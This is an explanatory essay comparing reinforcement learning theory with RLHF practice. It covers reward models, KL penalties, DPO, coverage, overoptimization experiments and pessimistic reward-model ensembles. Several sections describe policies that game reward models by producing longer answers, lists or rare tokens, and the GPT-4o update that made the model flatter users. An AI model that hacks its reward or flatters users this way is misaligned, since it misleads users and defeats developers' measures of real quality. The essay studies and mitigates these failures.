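# From reinforcement learning theory to language model alignment: which ideas carried over and which lost their rationale

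## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how to judge a borrowed idea

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more of it. Theorems in its mathematical theory state how much data a learning method needs to get close to the best achievable results. Four pieces of advice recur in the proofs: distrusting reward estimates that are based on little data (pessimism), trying uncertain actions to learn about them (optimism), gathering data from the program's current behaviour rather than an earlier version's, and keeping each change in behaviour small.

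Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, most famously in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. Their training methods include counterparts to all four pieces of advice. But the proofs behind that advice concern small or idealized problems, and a language model with billions of parameters satisfies few of their assumptions. A counterpart may work for the reason given in the proof, work for some other reason, or not work at all. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of the training procedure and of the quantities in the theorems.

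### The training pipeline

A language model is first trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. To address this, developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with well-written answers and train the model to imitate those answers. This step took roughly 10,000 examples in the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

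Good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct one. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, a point that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, give as the main motive for the next step. Annotators see a prompt $x$ with two answers and mark the one they prefer. To turn these marks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference:

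$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. The model rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also leaves the zero point of the reward scale undetermined, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

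The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

In the last step the language model becomes a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and training raises its expected reward while charging it for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step:

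$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and about 2.3 when the trained policy makes each of its answers ten times as likely as the reference policy did. A large $\beta$ keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, and a small one lets it move further away. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift to answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

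The usual optimizer for this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, before anyone applied it to chatbots. PPO samples a batch of answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts the KL penalty. It then compares each result with the score predicted by a second network, the value function, and makes answers that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely. PPO also uses clipping to limit how far each update can move the policy from the previous version. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty, which ties the policy to a reference that stays fixed throughout training.

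PPO is costly, since developers must generate answers all through training and keep several large networks running. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with both the separate reward model and the sampling by a short piece of algebra. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

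The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that everything adds up to one. That total runs over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

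The troublesome term now depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and the probability of a human choice depends on nothing but the policy and the reference policy. Write $s(y)$ for $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, taken at the answer $y$. Fitting the policy to the recorded choices then means minimizing the DPO loss:

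$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $s$ in place of the reward. Each step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and does so most strongly for pairs that the policy's implicit reward misranks. Algebraically, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, and early papers called them equivalent. On a finite dataset, they can produce different policies. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from the reference policy, in KL, when the data leave some answers out.

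Preference training is now one stage of longer recipes. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, runs supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then a small round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1 made much greater use of that last kind of training, and how several 2026 recipes train specialist models and merge them by distillation, in which one model learns from others. A program that checks arithmetic has far fewer blind spots than a network fitted to people's choices, so remedies for an unreliable reward are less necessary in those stages, but questions about exploration, data and the size of updates remain.

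### A whole answer as one action

In most of reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Although writing could be described this way, with each token as an action, theorists who study RLHF mostly treat the prompt as the situation and the entire answer as a single action that earns one reward and ends the episode. They call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because the learner sees a context, pulls one lever and gets one payout.

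Song and colleagues explain why the simplification is reasonable. Midway through an answer, the state is just the tokens so far, and adding another changes it in a completely predictable way, so the environment has no randomness to plan around. The reward also usually comes only once, at the end. But the simplification creates a huge number of actions, because each possible answer counts as one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them, so a useful guarantee has to rely on generalizing from one answer to similar ones. The simplification also suits a single prompt and reply much better than an agent that runs code and reads the output before continuing.

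### Offline and online learning

An offline method learns from a fixed dataset and gets no information about anything the dataset omits. An online method collects new data as it trains, so it can test the answers the current policy favours.

RLHF with PPO does not fit neatly into either the online or the offline category. Its answers are on-policy, meaning they are sampled from the policy as it trains, but the reward model that scores them was trained on a fixed set of older comparisons. Song and colleagues call it online because training uses the policy's own answers, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, class it as offline because training uses no new human judgements. DPO on a stored dataset is offline under either definition. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it reflects a real distinction. Fresh answers make it possible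 to measure the KL divergence directly during training, since it is defined as an average over the policy's own answers, but they add no information about what people prefer.

### Coverage

How far a fixed dataset can mislead a learner depends on its coverage, meaning how well it contains the answers that a given policy would produce. Huang and colleagues measure it by a coefficient, the expected ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, where the reference policy generated the answers that people compared:

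$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Despite the name, a large coefficient means poor coverage.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 1/0.20 = 5, and one that always answers C has a coefficient of 1/0.01 = 100. For a policy that splits evenly between B and C, the ratio is 0.5/0.20 = 2.5 on B and 0.5/0.01 = 50 on C, so its coefficient is their average, 26.25. Among 1,000 answers sampled from the reference policy, about 200 are B and about 10 are C.

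Suppose that B is the best answer and C is a poor one. With a single-policy guarantee, the amount of data a method needs grows with the coefficient of the policy one hopes to match, which is 5 here. With only an all-policy guarantee, it grows with the worst coefficient among all the policies that training might produce, which is 100. The gap comes from selection. Ten noisy appearances can easily leave C with an estimate far above its true value, and a method that picks the highest estimate will then pick C, however much data it has on B. More data on C would prevent this, as would pessimism, which lowers C's score because so little evidence supports it.

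Single-policy coverage is also both sufficient and necessary for offline learning, as Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Without it, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the data. That theorem uses the largest ratio, whereas Huang and colleagues use the average. Among other variants, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a tail probability, which is the probability that an answer drawn from the desired distribution is at least $N$ times likelier under that distribution than under the current model. They prove that this quantity governs the success of best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes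 got worse. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so an answer overweighted a hundredfold counts as 4.6 rather than 100. This is one reason to suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to substitute for pessimism.

### Overoptimization

Training moves a policy toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answers for which the reward model had few human comparisons to learn from. The score keeps rising even though true quality may not. Researchers had often noticed this effect, called overoptimization or reward hacking, but had not measured it carefully because each measurement of true quality would have required many new human judgements.

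In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgments by replacing the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

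The gold score rose, levelled off and fell while the proxy score was still climbing. As a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n and $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty's $\beta$.) The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the gold score there. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run that went up to 60,000.

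Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one. Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution, which in the terms of the theorems is a failure of coverage. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

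Their result on the KL penalty fits theory less well. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty acted much like early stopping, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve without raising the curve. They warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested only one environment. Using a gold model also means the experiment cannot reveal cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

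Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a limit on the true gain that a given number of comparisons can support. It grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. When $\log M$ is the smaller term, more comparisons raise the limit very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The measured peaks fit this form closely and rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about equally well. Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers and trained no policy, so they did not test the 2022 findings about PPO.

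Deployed models show the same pattern less neatly. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that a reward model happens to score highly. He also discusses the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model flattered users to an extreme degree, as an example of behaviour that preference data can reinforce when they give supportiveness more weight than accuracy. An overoptimized policy does score better, but on a measure that no longer tracks the goal. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does badly on new examples of its task.

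### Four questions and four verdicts

The KL penalty in the 2022 experiment illustrates why good results don't show how a method works. The penalty can be read as a form of pessimism because it discourages answers that are rare in the data, but in those runs it acted as a stopping rule. Judging a borrowed idea therefore requires examining its mechanism as well as its benchmark scores, and the same four questions apply in each case.

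1. What does the principle do in its proof? Pessimism, for instance, stops a learner from choosing an answer merely because noise inflated its estimate.
2. Which quantity carries it out? For pessimism it is a lower bound on the reward, with a margin that widens where data are thin and that covers the likely error.
3. Does the practical stand-in still do that job at language-model scale? Evidence here means measurements of the stand-in itself, such as whether a supposed gauge of uncertainty is in fact larger on the answers that the reward model gets wrong.
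4. Did practitioners take the idea from theory or arrive at it independently? Dates and citations can often tell. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, trace PPO and its predecessor TRPO to guarantees that theorists had proved by 2002. They also observe that the recipes of leading open models now show little agreement even on which objective to optimize.

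The answers lead to one of four verdicts. The rationale is *preserved* if the practical quantity plays the same role as it does in the proof. It is *partly preserved* if the quantity plays only part of that role, for example by guarding against one kind of error but not another. It is *lost* if the quantity does not play that role, even if the method improves results. It is *supplied afterwards* if the method was in use before a theory explained it. This last verdict concerns only the order of events, and the explanation may still be good or bad.

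A method can still be useful after it loses its original rationale. If a penalty meant to express uncertainty helps only by ending training sooner, a developer could get the same benefit more simply by stopping training early. But the theorem behind the penalty then gives no reason to expect that benefit with a different reward model or dataset.

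## Pessimism and reward model ensembles

The most direct way to bring pessimism into RLHF is to change only the reward. The policy trains on the lowest reward that is plausible for an answer given the data, instead of the reward model's best estimate. Theorists have proved that this works in settings much simpler than a language model. Most of the difficulty in practice lies in replacing the lower bound used in the proofs with something a neural network can supply, usually the disagreement among several reward models.

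### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses a simple bandit to explain the problem. A learner has a fixed record of past tries. Each try of option $a$ returns its true average reward $\mu(a)$ plus random noise with a variance of 1. The learner's estimate $\hat\mu(a)$ is the average of the $N(a)$ recorded rewards for that option. The estimate is right on average, and its error has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$. A greedy learner picks the option with the highest estimate.

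Although each estimate is unbiased, the estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high, because the learner chose it for being high. Suppose one good option has a true reward of 1 and 100 recorded tries, while twenty bad options each have a true reward of 0 and one recorded try. The highest estimate among the bad options will be about 1.9 on average, and the greedy learner will pick a bad option about 96% of the time. More tries of the good option would hardly help, since its estimate is already accurate. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. The choice and the errors depend on the same data, so the learner tends to choose options whose errors are positive.

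The remedy is to subtract a margin $\Gamma(a)$ from each estimate before choosing. The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, all the estimates are within their margins of the truth at once. In the example, $\Gamma(a) = 3/\sqrt{N(a)}$ achieves this for all twenty-one options about 94% of the time. The good option's score drops from about 1 to about 0.7. Each bad option loses 3 points, so it needs an estimate above 3.7 to win, and the chance that any of them does is only about 0.2%.

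The proof takes one line. Let $a^*$ be the best option and $\hat a$ the option with the highest lowered score. If the margins hold, then

$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The outer steps use the margins, and the middle step uses the fact that the learner chose $\hat a$. The learner therefore loses at most twice the margin on the best option. This bound doesn't depend on the margins on the bad options, so the learner doesn't need good data about them, which makes this a single-policy guarantee. Jin and colleagues prove the same result for problems with many steps, where the margins add up along the optimal policy's path. They also show that no method can do much better for a class of linear problems.

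All of this depends on a valid margin $\Gamma$. In the linear case, if a vector $\phi(a)$ describes each option's features, a valid margin is a constant times $\sqrt{\phi(a)^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi(a)}$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. The margin is wide for options whose features point in a direction with little data.

### The same failure with human comparisons

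In RLHF, the data are comparisons rather than rewards. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended the argument to this case. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is roughly like freezing a language model and training only a new final layer. Standard reward model training then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the recorded choices most probable. With more data, the estimate approaches the true weights, but only for combinations of features on which the compared answers differ.

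To show that this can fail badly, they constructed an example with four answers and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset has $n$ comparisons. All but one are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which differ only in the second feature, so they determine that feature's weight very precisely. The estimate of the first feature's weight depends on the one remaining comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The annotator prefers $a_2$, the worse answer, about 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses about one point of reward. Raising $n$ doesn't help, because the extra comparisons are all between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Zhu and colleagues prove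 that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

Their pessimistic version considers every set of weights within a confidence region around the estimate and scores a policy by the worst of them. This greatly lowers the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which depend on the poorly known first weight, but barely changes the score of $a_4$, which depends only on the second. The loss now shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

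The data cover the best answer, $a_4$, even though it never appears in them, because it differs from $a_3$ in the same way that $a_1$ differs from $a_2$. A language model needs this kind of generalization because any dataset contains few of the possible answers. But it depends on having the right features and keeping them fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards has an extra term that doesn't vanish with more data, and they left removing it as an open problem.

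### Disagreement as a substitute for the margin

A neural reward model outputs a score without a margin of error. The usual substitute is to measure disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in some random aspect of their training. Researchers treat an answer's score as reliable when the models give similar scores and lower it when they disagree.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ into one reward:

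- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Taking the mean is not pessimistic. For the variance rule, Coste and colleagues cite offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning algorithms from 2019 to 2021, so the idea reached reward models at least partly through earlier practical methods rather than directly from the theorems.

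Suppose three reward models score three answers. Answer A is sound, B exploits errors in the first two models, and C exploits an error that all three share.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | −1.33 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks B above A. The minimum ranks A above B, and so does the variance rule for any $\lambda$ above about 0.115. But every rule ranks C first. When the models share an error, their scores agree, so the pessimistic rules apply no penalty. How much an ensemble can help therefore depends on whether the policy mostly finds answers like B or like C during training.

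The pessimistic rules can fail even on answers like B, because the Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of the scale free for each prompt. Suppose we add 10 to all of the third model's scores in the table. A now scores 2, 2 and 12, and B scores 6, 4 and 9. The minimum is 2 for A and 4 for B, so that rule now prefers B. The variance rule also prefers B, with a score of 4.2 against −5.8 for A. The third model still rates A three points above B, but the offset masks this difference under both rules. Ranking by the mean is unaffected, since the offset raises the mean of every answer to the prompt by the same amount.

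Comparisons carry information only about differences between answers' scores. To deal with this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero. Zhu and colleagues ran into the same issue in their proof, where the uncertainty margin on a single answer can be infinite even when the margin on its difference from a reference answer is small. Their algorithm therefore subtracts a reference from every answer's features.

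More fundamentally, the margin in the theorems reflects how far the estimate could move if the annotators had happened to choose differently, whereas disagreement between seeds reflects how far it could move if the training run had gone differently. Five reward models fitted with different random seeds to the comparisons in the four-answer example would all end up with the same values for the two weights that matter, because the likelihood has a single best value for each. If the lone comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$ had gone the wrong way, all five would favour $a_1$ or $a_2$ with no disagreement, even though the theoretical margin there is very wide.

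Neither quantity includes the other. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Zhu and colleagues' confidence region covers only the uncertainty due to a limited number of comparisons, not uncertainty in the features that a model learned in pretraining.

### One formula for the three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived them all from one expression. They treat the reward for an answer as a random quantity with distribution $p$. In an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The adversary's best result is

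$$\min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\} \;=\; -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary does this by multiplying the probability of each possible reward $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which gives low scores more weight. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty keeps the adversary closer to $p$, and the expression approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the expression approaches that score. If $p$ is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the expression equals the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

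Answer B in the table scores 2.55 at $\beta = 10$, 0.09 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.89 at $\beta = 0.1$. It scores lower than A when $\beta$ is below about 4.5. A and C score 2 and 4 at every $\beta$, so C always wins.

The formula also shows a flaw in the variance rule. At $\beta = 1$ ($\lambda = 0.5$), the rule gives B a score of −1.33, lower than any of the three models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. They admit that a variance estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

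The derivation clarifies what each rule assumes, but it doesn't show that pessimism is the right response to uncertainty. The same paper also considers a Bayesian model in which the probability that an answer is "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward. Averaging over the possible rewards then gives $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which *raises* the score of uncertain answers. The minus sign in the pessimistic rule comes from choosing to guard against the worst case.

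The recommended value of $\lambda$ is also doubtful. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's $\beta$ equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient, though they note that the two have distinct roles. At a KL coefficient of 0.01, which worked well for Coste and colleagues, this would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, but Coste and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, but the main text of their paper contains no experiments that could settle the matter.

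### What ensembles achieved in 2023

In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported negative results for ensembles of reward models. They guessed that their models were too similar because all of them had started from the same pretrained network. Two studies in 2023 had more encouraging results, but differed on how much ensembles help.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models 44 million. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped.

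With best-of-n sampling, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With clean labels, none of the rules led to overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. With noisy labels, the mean led to overoptimization but the two pessimistic rules didn't.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which led to a much lower final score.

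Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed. When the policy trained on their mean, the variance among them grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The policy was drifting toward answers on which the models disagreed, much as the theory of greedy choice would predict. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%, and the true score ended higher. In this experiment, disagreement marked at least some of the errors that the policy would otherwise have exploited.

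But the set-up favoured ensembles. The flipped labels were random, so they weren't biased towards any type of answer, such as long ones. Human judgements can have consistent biases like that, and every model trained on them may learn the same ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google trained reward models for three tasks. They used existing human comparisons for two of them, summarizing posts and continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant. The third task rewarded factual consistency and used a different kind of label. To learn how different the members of an ensemble need to be, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one as a reward model five times per task, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

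The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models differed much more when they had to choose the best of many new answers. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two of the largest models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and only 40% of the time if they did not.

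The team then built ensembles of five. For the largest models and the best of 64 summaries, they measured how often a still larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy. Using the mean rule, an ensemble with different pretraining seeds won 90% of the time, an ensemble that differed only in its fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and a single reward model won 85.3%. For summaries, every rule did better with different pretraining seeds than any rule did with only different fine-tuning seeds. For dialogue, the choice of rule made more difference than the seeds:

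| Win rate (%) | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, pretraining seeds | 90.0 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| Dialogue, pretraining seeds | 81.6 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | 80.5 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |

For dialogue, the choice was among 32 answers, and a single model won 77.9% of the time. The plain mean came first in every row. The pessimistic rules led by at most about a percentage point for summaries with the smallest reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that high variance was a bigger problem.

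### How much of the gain comes from pessimism?

If the mean does as well as the pessimistic rules, much of the benefit probably comes from averaging. Suppose five reward models have independent, equally large errors. Averaging them reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 55%. The largest overestimate shrinks correspondingly, so greedy choice does less harm. Averaging shrinks independent errors everywhere without using a lower bound, whereas the margin in the theorems changes the ranking by penalizing answers with little evidence behind them.

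The noisy-label results of Coste and colleagues are the best evidence that pessimism improves on averaging. Optimizing the ensemble mean led to overoptimization in those experiments, while the other rules avoided it. In the noisy PPO runs, the mean needed a KL weight of 0.1 for its best result, compared with 0.01 for the pessimistic rules. One way to reconcile the two studies is that pessimism helps when the individual reward models are small or their labels are very noisy, because averaging five such models still leaves large errors. With better reward models, averaging removes most of the errors that a penalty on disagreement could have caught, and the remaining errors are mostly shared across the ensemble.

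Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members shared many errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, policies trained on individual ensemble members changed in the same direction, so the members' scores didn't differ in a way that could have exposed the problem.

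In the list example, the labels showed no obvious preference for lists, so the reward models seem to have extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy moved beyond the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between the classes they learned to separate, but underestimate it far from the training data. Pessimism needs accurate estimates far from the data because optimization pushes the policy there.

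These ensembles therefore preserve only part of the rationale for pessimism. Penalizing disagreement protects against errors that only one or two reward models make, for roughly the reason the theory gives. But the theorem needs a margin that covers the error on every answer at once, and when the models share an error, the margin is close to zero while the error is large. Adding similar models wouldn't fix this. Coste and colleagues saw little improvement beyond four or five members.

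### Weight averaging and Gemma 3

Scoring every sampled answer with five reward models takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which avoid the extra scoring by combining several reward models into one. The developer fine-tunes the models from the same starting point with different training settings, then averages their parameters.

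Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage of their training used an improved version of WARM. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from the results of running code, and from known answers to mathematical problems. The report's description of this stage mentions no penalty for disagreement among the reward models.

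A single averaged network also has no disagreement left to penalize. To see whether averaging the parameters could build in some pessimism anyway, let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of the $i$-th reward model, $\bar\theta$ their average and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the score at $\bar\theta$. If the models are close together, then for any given answer

$$r_{\bar\theta} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_{\theta_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{2k}\sum_i (\theta_i-\bar\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

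The first term is the ordinary mean of the scores. The second can be positive or negative, depending on how the score curves around $\bar\theta$, and there is no reason to expect it to lower the scores of answers with little evidence. So weight averaging keeps roughly the benefit of the mean rule but loses the pessimism. Hahami and colleagues similarly describe it as giving up information about the distribution of rewards in exchange for robustness. The rationale for pessimism therefore doesn't justify weight averaging, even if the method improves results. The averaged models also share a pretrained network, as do the members of the less diverse ensembles studied by Eisenstein and colleagues.

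### Cheaper and learned forms of pessimism

Other researchers have tried to estimate uncertainty without using several full networks. One approach freezes the body of the reward model and trains several output layers on top of it. Another, which Hahami and colleagues find especially promising, fits a probability distribution over the weights of a single output layer. One run of the network plus a matrix multiplication then gives the mean and variance of each answer's reward.

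With frozen features, this second method is close to the original theory, since its variance has essentially the same form as $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ in the linear margin. Unlike disagreement between seeds, this variance would be large in the four-answer example, where one weight is estimated from a single comparison. But the method depends on the quality of the frozen features. If the network gives a strange answer nearly the same features as an ordinary good one, the variance will be small even though the score is wrong.

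Another option is to train the reward model to predict a distribution of possible rewards and have the policy maximize a low quantile. The distribution doesn't have to be normal, but its spread must reflect the reward model's uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues consider this kind of calibration a condition for every such method. They argue that standard comparison data make it harder to achieve, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label.

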